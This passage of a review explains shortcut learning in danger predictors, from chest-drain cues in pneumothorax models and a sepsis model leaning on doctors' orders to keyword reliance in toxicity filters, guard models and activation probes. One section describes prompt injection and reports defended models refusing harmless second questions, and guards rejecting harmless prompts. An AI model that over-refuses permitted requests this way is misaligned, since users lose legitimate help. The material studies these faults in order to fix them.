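Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this general problem hidden stratification. A labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups, and the model does much worse on some than on others. To find these subgroups, experts can list the important ones in advance and label them in the test set, but this only covers the ones they think of. A person can also look for patterns in the model's errors, as Oakden-Rayner did, but can easily miss a rare subgroup. A third method uses a program to cluster the model's representations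 of the test images and compare the clusters' error rates. On the pneumothorax images, 84% of the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% of the high-error cluster. The program failed to separate the known subgroups in a collection of limb X-rays, so it can only supplement human review.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with CheXpert, Stanford's public collection of X-rays. They trained networks on up to 24,000 images and tested them on 300 patients with pneumothorax and 300 without. The AUC was 0.77 when none of the pneumothorax patients had drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.85 when all did. More training data narrowed the gap between all and none only a little, from about 0.10 with 4,000 images to 0.08 with 24,000.

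Their test also shows that the network relied on image features other than the drain. None of the 300 comparison patients had a drain, so a model that detected only drains would have scored close to 1.0 on the drained patients and 0.5 on the undrained ones. The actual scores were much closer together.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues then tested the same networks on NIH images, and the gap grew to 0.16. This fits Zech and colleagues' warning that a shortcut based on drains can still work at another hospital. An outside test that reported only the overall AUC would show that performance had fallen, but not for which patients.

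### Are undrained cases simply harder?

The gap between the groups does not prove that any of these models used the drain. Doctors tend to drain large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see, and may leave small ones to heal, so difficulty alone can produce a gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture detector that caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, with no sign that treatment was involved. Labeling errors may also contribute. If software wrongly extracts "pneumothorax" from some reports on undrained patients, a model that correctly finds none will be counted as missing it.

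*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays for detection of missed pneumothorax* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) offers some evidence against both explanations. Radiologists had checked the labels in its test set, which contained 156 drained and 39 undrained pneumothoraces. Two older, openly available models still did worse on the undrained cases, so label errors cannot fully explain the gap. However, one of the paper's new networks scored 0.941 on both groups. If the undrained cases were much harder to see, that network should have scored lower on them.

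| Model and test images | All pneumothoraces | With drains | Without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, trained and tested on NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, trained and tested on CheXpert | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| The same networks, tested on NIH | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.655 |
| Better of the two older models tested by Graf and colleagues | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.816 |
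| New network that Graf and colleagues trained on whole images | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

I would not lean heavily on 39 patients.

With so few undrained cases, an AUC near 0.94 is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. Another of the new networks, which examined only the four areas where small pneumothoraces usually appear, did perform worse on undrained cases (0.878, compared with 0.946 with drains).

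Graf and colleagues also used their detector to search 20,000 X-ray studies for pneumothoraces that the radiologist's report had not mentioned. They skipped every study with a drain because the staff evidently knew about those patients. The system flagged 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed nine missed pneumothoraces.

Better evidence that models use drains comes from patients without pneumothorax, who have no collapsed lung whose size could affect the score. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the NIH and CheXpert images and applied a slice discovery method, a more elaborate version of the clustering described above. It groups images by the network's representation of them and finds the groups with the best and worst predictions. These groups differed in how many patients had drains, so the researchers compared the networks' scores for patients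 with and without drains. Scores were consistently higher with a drain, for both men and women. In CheXpert, where images without pneumothorax were labelled for drains, this was also true of patients without pneumothorax.

Drains also seem to explain why several earlier studies found that chest X-ray models performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Researchers had already dismissed breast shadows as the cause. Among CheXpert patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had drains and 14.7% of the women. A model that treats drains as a sign of pneumothorax would therefore give more false alarms for men. Olesen and colleagues found a significant difference in AUC between the sexes on ordinary test data (p < 0.001), but not after they made drains equally common in both (p > 0.1).

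This evidence is not conclusive, because a non-significant difference does not prove equality and the sexes also differed in their other illnesses. A patient whose drain is still in place may have a remnant of the pneumothorax that the report didn't mention. Non-experts supplied some of the drain labels, and about half of the NIH pneumothoraces had drains in this study, compared with 80% in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set. None of these studies removed the drain from an otherwise unchanged X-ray, which could settle the matter. Still, the higher scores in patients without pneumothorax are hard to explain unless the networks responded to the drain or something that usually comes with it.

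Olesen and colleagues found a similar pattern for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. The likely proxy was the cable of a heart monitor. Among patients without atelectasis, cables were visible in 95% of the images they checked from the group where the model did worst and 10% from the group where it did best. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. A monitor is a sign that somebody thought the patient needed watching, though it doesn't treat the lung.

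### Ink, rulers and scale bars

Skin-lesion models allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can add a mark to a photograph without changing the lesion. Winkler, Sies and Fink did this with scale bars, the printed rulers that some cameras add to magnified images of the skin. The network's AUC was 0.953 without the bars. With them, it detected about as many melanomas as before, between 87% and 95.7%. But four of the bars greatly increased false alarms, and with these the network correctly classified at most 43.9% of the harmless lesions, and in the worst case none.

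Two of the bars reduced the AUC, to 0.848 and 0.520. With the worst bar, the network ranked melanomas above harmless lesions only slightly more often than chance. The effect of these two bars must have varied from image to image, because adding the same amount to every score would have pushed more harmless lesions over the threshold without changing the order of the scores or the AUC.

The experiment shows that the network's output depended on the bars, but not why. Bars may have appeared more often beside melanomas in the training images, or they may have been rare in those images and caused errors because they were unfamiliar. The direction of the errors fits the first explanation better, since the bars led the network to rate harmless lesions as dangerous but did not lead it to rate melanomas as safe.

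Similar evidence exists for surgical ink. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding skin markings to an image could reverse a network's answer, and Kelly and colleagues report that such markings raised melanoma scores and caused false alarms. The familiar story about the ruler has weaker support. Kelly and colleagues retell it as a study's finding but do not report how much a ruler raised the score. The story is plausible, particularly given the results with scale bars, but it is mostly useful as an illustration.

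Kelly and colleagues also mention a hip-fracture detector that benefited from information about which scans staff had marked "urgent". That label records a doctor's often correct suspicion rather than the condition of the bone. Hospital records contain much information of this kind.

### When treatment hides the danger

A drain or an ink mark leads a model to predict danger that somebody has already noticed. Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example, which comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

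One program in the project produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent patients with asthma home.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The team assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that fault, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about others they didn't know of. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose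 logistic regression, in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used a model of the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ that of a pair of features. Since the contributions are separate, a doctor can look at a graph of each one and redraw or delete it. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the less readable methods they compared it with, and it had again learned that asthma was protective.

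Other graphs were suspicious for the same reason. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, possibly because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The predicted risk was also lower if nobody had measured the patient's blood urea, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well.

A little arithmetic shows how treatment can reverse the order of two risks. Let r be a group's risk of death without intensive care, t the share of the group who receive it and e the share of deaths it prevents. The records then show a death rate of

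r × (1 − t × e)

Suppose that untreated pneumonia would kill 20% of patients with asthma and 12% of the others, and that intensive care prevents 60% of deaths. If 95% of the asthma patients receive it and 10% of the others, the recorded death rates are 8.6% and 11.3%. A model that learns these rates has made no statistical error. It predicts what happens to patients under the hospital's existing rules, while the doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know r. (A robot's safety critic has a related problem, since its failure labels depend on how the controller behaves.)

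More data from the same hospital would not help, because hardly any of the asthma patients went without intensive care. Correcting the asthma term would probably make the model look slightly less accurate in ordinary testing, since the test patients received the same care. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomly varying treatment to collect better data is usually unethical.

The explanation came from doctors' judgement, not an experiment. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the episode, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. If so, some of them were less ill when they arrived, and part of their lower risk was genuine. But that benefit would come from arriving early, and it would still be wrong to conclude that asthma protects a patient whom the hospital sends home.

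### Sepsis alerts and doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a widely used model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 throughout a hospital stay. The first version used antibiotics as one of its predictors, although doctors often give them because they already suspect sepsis.

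In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested that version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay and calculated the AUC three times. The first used every score up to discharge, and the second used only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The third also excluded scores from after a doctor first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all of which can indicate that someone suspects sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

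| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the strictest test, the model did no better than guessing, and its alerts were correct about as often as random picks would be. The AUC was 0.61 for scores from before any order for fluids but 0.53 for scores from before an order for a blood culture, which doctors may request when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encoded that suspicion.

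However, the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates the effect, because any model has less information to use early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So most of the original model's loss of 0.15 may be due to the earlier, harder prediction, and only the extra 0.06 or so to its use of orders. This estimate is rough because the two models also differed in other ways.

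Epic disputed the practical conclusion. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a spokesperson who said that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published evidence of benefits to patients. The model could help patients even if its predictions partly reflect doctors' existing suspicion, since an alert might pass one doctor's concern on to a colleague. But that wouldn't mean it detects sepsis before doctors suspect it, and Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

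Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own data, and it performs much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The small drop suggests that the new model does not depend much on those orders being in the record. Most alerts were still false. At thresholds that caught 60% of the sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct.

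Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a less clear result at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The second version had an AUC of 0.89, which did not fall when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. The model may have relied on lactate orders, but the AUC could also have fallen because the patients included were different. Another measure, which usually rises when sepsis is more common in the test group, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under the same restriction.

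Evaluating these models on each patient's highest score also makes them look more accurate than they are in use. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version by that method, but 0.62 when they evaluated every score separately. A doctor sees the current score and cannot know whether it will be the patient's highest.

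A test restricted to the time before treatment still relies on a label for sepsis, and doctors' actions shape that label too. Michigan researchers who had validated the first version of Epic's model complained that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The newer studies use a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, but its timing is also questionable. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians, who read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time that Sepsis-3 assigned, so a model can predict sepsis several hours before that onset time and still be later than the clinicians.

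Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis and nobody noticed, the record would normally show neither, and the patient would count as a case without sepsis. The hospital would have wanted an alert for that patient, but the study would have scored it as a false alarm.

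## Text filters that react to words and phrasing

In text, the hazard is a threat, an insult or a request for help with a crime. Harmless messages can contain the same words, so a filter trained on labelled examples can learn to classify messages mostly by their words rather than by how those words are used.

### Identity terms and dialect

Early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test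 data from the same source, about 58% of those containing the word were toxic, six times the overall rate.

Ordinary testing would hardly reveal this. By the formula given earlier for hospitals, a rule that flagged every comment containing "gay" and no others would have an AUC of only 0.51, because 97% of toxic comments don't contain the word. A model can be badly wrong about comments that mention a given identity group and still score well overall, because few comments mention one, whereas every X-ray comes from some hospital.

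Dixon and colleagues therefore put identity terms into sentence templates, half of them toxic, to make 77,000 test sentences. They measured the gap between each term's false-alarm rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. They then retrained the model with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, that contained the most affected terms. The total gap fell by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, while the AUC on ordinary comments stayed at 0.96. Adding 4,620 random passages instead did not reduce the gap, so the improvement came from what the new examples contained.

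Raters' judgements, as well as sampling, can link harmless language to the toxic label. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" in two widely used collections. They trained a classifier on each collection. The first labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second classifier's false-alarm rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

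The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%), presumably because most of the tweets in African American English had the offensive label. The false-alarm rates may even be too low, because when a rater wrongly labeled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did the same, its answer counted as correct.

To test the raters, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets. When workers had no further information, 42.5% of their ratings of tweets in African American English marked the tweet as potentially offensive to someone. This fell to 33.1% when the task named the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and 75% of all the workers were White. But the text was the same in each condition,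 so the original ratings must have depended partly on what workers assumed about the writer.

Developers have also used toxicity scores to filter the text they train language models on, which can pass the fault on to those models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) examined outputs flagged by Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the flagged outputs from an ordinary model and 30.2% of those from a model trained on filtered text. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged 32% to be false alarms and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear. The filtered model probably produced less real abuse, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the outputs Perspective still flagged.

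Newer systems have similar faults. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two toxicity classifiers on harmless examples of queer slang, and they flagged 7.8% and 31.2% of them. Using language models as raters does not solve the labelling problem either. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated text in African American English as more toxic, although the average difference was small. Dialect can also cause filters to miss harmful text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that one filter for image generators over-flagged harmless prompts in non-standard English, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed harmful ones.

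### Keywords in guard models

Guard models are classifiers that screen the requests people send to a language model, the answers it gives, or both. Most are themselves language models with billions of parameters. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) investigated how far guard models rely on keywords rather than the meaning of a request.

They began with the training data of WildGuard, an openly documented guard, and measured the association between each word w and label y by local mutual information:

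LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

The logarithm is large when the word makes the label much more likely than usual. The factor p(w, y) measures how often the word and the label occur together, so a common word with a modest association can outrank a rare word that occurs only in harmful prompts. The five entries most associated with the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words associated with the harmful label included "Write", "Create" and "the". Much of the data was machine-generated, and its safe examples were typically questions and its harmful ones commands.

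The researchers then gave guards meaningless strings of words drawn from the 100 most associated with the harmful label. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally rejected more strings as the number of these words grew, which did not happen with random words. Words typical of safe prompts had the opposite effect, much more strongly in NemoGuard than in WildGuard. The test is artificial, though, and it isn't obvious whether a guard should reject a meaningless string of suspicious words.

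The comparison of six public test sets is closer to normal use. The table gives WildGuard's results and the average shares of words in each prompt that came from the safe-associated and harmful-associated lists.

| Data | Safe prompts: safe / harmful words | Harmful prompts: safe / harmful words | Harmful prompts caught | Rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% / 16.5% | 9.6% / 34.4% | – | – |
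| XSTest | 29.4% / 13.2% | 36.2% / 13.5% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% / 27.6% | 10.6% / 34.7% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% / 31.2% | 2.5% / 34.3% | 99.0% | 68.8% |
| OpenAIMod | 7.3% / 26.3% | 7.4% / 24.7% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% / 23.8% | 8.5% / 30.5% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
| ORBench | 14.6% / 29.8% | 18.4% / 28.3% | 99.2% | 39.9% |

Almost all of WildGuard's rejections were correct on XSTest, where the safe prompts resembled those in the training data. In the other five test sets, the safe prompts contained more words associated with harmful prompts than with safe ones, and WildGuard wrongly rejected many of them in four of those sets. Tasawong and colleagues attribute these errors to the filter using keywords as a shortcut.

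The table supports a more limited conclusion. The share of rejections that are correct also depends on how many prompts in the set are harmful, and ORBench was designed to provoke wrongful refusals. The harmful prompts in XSTest contain even more safe-associated words than the safe prompts in the training data. A guard that relied on keywords alone would have passed most of them, but WildGuard caught 91.5%, so it must have used a good deal of other information.

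Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of keywords from the finished guard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the sentence but keeps the keywords, and ran the guard on the result. They then subtracted a multiple of this output from the original one:

adjusted output = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

Here f(X) is the guard's raw output for prompt X, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of associated words in the prompt. At full strength, correcting for harmful-associated words raised the average share of correct rejections from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised the share caught to 95.0% and lowered the share of correct rejections to 65.1%.

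Moving the guard's threshold would produce a similar tradeoff. The correction weakens one source of evidence without making the guard better at recognizing what the user wants, so the guard also misclassifies the cases that keywords had helped it get right. Shuffling also leaves some legitimate evidence in place, since a scrambled request for bomb-making instructions still mentions a bomb. The researchers concluded that developers need to address the shortcut during training, when the guard can still learn something to replace it.

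Guards that screen answers can also learn to treat the language of refusal as evidence of safety, because developers often collect harmless answers from models trained to refuse harmful requests and harmful answers from models without that training. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, and found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "harmless". Guards trained on such data learned this association, which makes them less reliable when an answer contains both a refusal and harmful content.

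### Position and wording in defences against prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone adds instructions to a prompt, or hides them in a web page or document that a language model will read, to make the model follow them instead of its legitimate ones. Some defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks and harmless prompts, while others, called prompt guards, are separate filters. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on inputs that contained no attack.

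In the first test, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions. Without a defence, the language model Llama 3 refused 0.5% of first questions and 4% of second ones. After fine-tuning with a defence called StruQ, it refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones. Another defence, SecAlign, had a similar effect on the language model Mistral, which then refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. SecAlign had a smaller effect on Llama 3, which refused 34% of second questions.

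The likely cause is that injected instructions usually come late in the training prompts. Position is a meaningful cue, because an injected instruction by definition appears where it has no authority, which is usually after the real task. But the defended models had apparently learned a rule too crude to allow for a user who asks two questions and wants both answered.

To test the effect of wording, Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. They compared these with ordinary harmless prompts, and then with the same 113 prompts with those words removed.

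| Prompt guard | Ordinary harmless prompts rejected | Harmless prompts with attack words rejected | Same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper emphasises the increase in rejections over ordinary prompts, which reaches 49 percentage points for LakeraGuard. That figure overstates the effect of the words, because the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. Removing the words reduced LakeraGuard's rejections by only 11 points, so most of the increase had some other cause. ProtectAIv2's rejections fell by 30 points, which is strong evidence that it relied on the words. Deepset's rejection rate hardly changed, but it rejects so many harmless prompts that it would be of little use.

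The fine-tuned defences were less sensitive to these words than the worst prompt guards. Llama 3 with SecAlign rejected 15.9% of the prompts with attack words, while the undefended model rejected 7.1%. Mistral with SecAlign rejected none of them, even though it refused almost nine in ten second questions. A defence can therefore pass a test for one shortcut while relying heavily on another.

### A self-harm detector trained on two forums

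Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a detector intended to flag self-harm in conversations with language models. Its training data came from Reddit, where posts from the SuicideWatch forum counted as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers counted as harmless. Anything that distinguishes the two forums therefore also predicts the label, as with the COVID-19 detectors whose positive and negative X-rays came from different collections.

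On new posts from the same forums, the detector caught 96.0% of the self-harm posts, and 98.1% of its warnings were correct. Only 30.2% of its warnings were correct on 20,000 entries from a company's logs of language-model use, and between 0% and 12.7% were correct on three smaller sets of questions, background texts and answers. Zhang and Ren call the detector almost unusable because of false alarms.

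However, the detector wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless text in the logs than on Reddit, 0.37% compared with 1.77%. The published percentages imply that 89 of the 20,000 log entries involved self-harm, and that the detector flagged 106 entries, 32 of them correctly. With its Reddit error rates, it would have caught about 85 real cases in the logs and raised about 350 false alarms, so fewer than 20% of its warnings would have been correct. The rarity of real cases therefore explains why most of its warnings were false. The detector did become worse at catching real cases, missing 64% of them in the logs compared with 4% on Reddit.

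An experiment with paraphrases supports the same conclusion. When Zhang and Ren had a language model reword the Reddit test posts, the share of self-harm posts caught fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false-alarm rate barely changed (1.77% to 1.87%). They used an automatic measure to check that the new versions were similar in meaning, but this was not a strict test. One published paraphrase left out the writer's statement about feeling alone, so some posts may have lost part of the evidence as well as their original phrasing.

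### Cost models for language-model responses

Guards usually act after training is over. A cost model can influence what a language model learns in the first place. In Safe RLHF, a method for training language models with human feedback, one network scores how helpful a response is and another, the cost model, scores how harmful it is. Training looks for responses y to prompts x that

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

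where r is the helpfulness score, c the cost and d a limit on the average cost. If c reacts to certain words, the language model has an incentive to avoid the words, which is easier than avoiding harm and may make it less useful.

There is little direct evidence on whether learned cost models have this fault. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model does. In one of their examples, a response tells a novelist that a lock can't realistically be picked without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scored it 0.80, on the unsafe side. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". These results are suggestive, but they are a few chosen examples from a paper that proposes a rival method. A stronger test would change the suspicious words in many responses while keeping the meaning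 the same.

Pandit and colleagues also identify a possible fault unrelated to keywords. Safe RLHF trains its cost model partly on comparisons, in which the more harmful of two responses should get the higher cost, even if both are harmless. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, one per response, so five responses give ten comparisons and five labels. In the paper's worked example, the comparisons push a harmless response into the unsafe range. The cost model could avoid this by ranking all the harmless responses within the safe range, so the example shows that the error is possible but not how common it is.

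The closest other evidence is about reward models, which score how good a response is and are used to train language models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which these models were 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American English and often preferred other texts. That research suggests reward models can learn the same associations as toxicity classifiers, though it doesn't measure harm scores.

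### Words as evidence of harm

A filter should treat vocabulary as evidence, because most threats use threatening words and a slur aimed at someone can itself be the harm. It should give the words less weight when the rest of the message suggests no harm.

Some filters manage this for words they have often seen in harmless use. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes an earlier test of four hate-speech classifiers that handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of the sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur for their own group. This fits Dixon and colleagues' explanation for identity terms, since harmless swearing is common in training data and reclaimed slurs are probably much rarer.

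Sabadin and colleagues also tested five openly available systems on sentences whose vocabulary is a poor guide to whether they are harmful. The harmful sentences were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones shared vocabulary with hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it. The table gives the results for English. The word list and the human annotators give only a yes or no, so the AUC column shows the average of their accuracy on harmful cases and their accuracy on harmless ones, which equals the AUC for yes-or-no answers.

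| System | AUC | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 0.43 | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.73 | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.84 | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.87 | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Individual human annotators | 0.99 | – | – |

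The larger guards clearly relied less on vocabulary than the word list or the older classifier did. PolyGuard ranked the sentences best but flagged the largest number of harmless ones, so a higher threshold would suit it better on this test. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because the English test set kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed with the intended label, and because developers designed the guards to judge requests to language models, not hate speech.

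Averaged over nine of the eleven languages tested, the small Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.65, while the large one and PolyGuard both had 0.81. Larger models were not better in every language, though. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, none of the three scored above 0.59, even though PolyGuard's training had included both languages.

Larger size and written reasoning also seem to weaken the refusal shortcut. Feng and colleagues found it was generally weaker in the larger guards within a family. It was also weaker, but still present, in guards that were trained on similarly unbalanced data but reason in writing before giving a verdict.

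Even a perfect filter for single messages would miss some harm. Sabadin and colleagues imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" sent to a 13-year-old, once by an unknown adult and once by an older sibling planning a surprise present. The words are the same, so a filter can tell the two messages apart only with information about who sent them and what came before.

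## Probes for harmful requests inside language models

A guard model runs separately from the language model it protects, so each request is processed twice. Developers can avoid this duplication by training a probe on the language model's representation of the request. The probe adds almost no computation because it only takes a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already produced. It might also depend less on vocabulary than a text filter, since a model that can answer a request presumably represents what the user wants.

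The probes in earlier sections tested what a network encodes. A probe for harmful requests is itself a danger predictor, so it can learn a shortcut even if the language model encodes the hazard.

### From prompt to warning

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn updates every token's vector, using information from the tokens before it. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 vectors.

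To build a probe, a developer first decides which of these vectors to use. Many choose the last token, because only its vector can contain information from the whole prompt. Others average several tokens, and the choice of layer also varies. The developer then runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled prompts through the model, records the chosen vector x for each, and trains a linear classifier that computes

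score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here d is the length of the vector, each w is a learned weight and b is a constant. The probe flags a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold, which is zero by default.

A probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate a few hundred training prompts into harmful and harmless. The vector contains information about a prompt's topic, format, length and phrasing as well as its purpose, and training can put weight on any of these that differ between the two groups.

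### High accuracy that disappeared on new datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activations in the last layer of seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took the harmless prompts from one public dataset and the harmful prompts from another. On new prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

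They then tested the probes on datasets the probes hadn't been trained on. The table shows the share of prompts flagged, as a range across the seven models. A perfect probe would flag every prompt in HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests, and none in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions.

| Source of harmful training prompts | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged |
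|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. Naive Bayes correctly classified between 84% and 100% of test prompts from the training datasets, and usually more than 95%. Counting words is therefore enough to do well on the original test, so a high score can't show that the probes learned anything more. The probes may still have used something other than words, since two classifiers can reach the same score by different means. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were also right 94% to 98% of the time.

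In a more informative experiment, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o changed the structure of the same sentences, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The researchers concluded that the probes relied heavily on how a request was phrased. They also found that the probes depended on alarming words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

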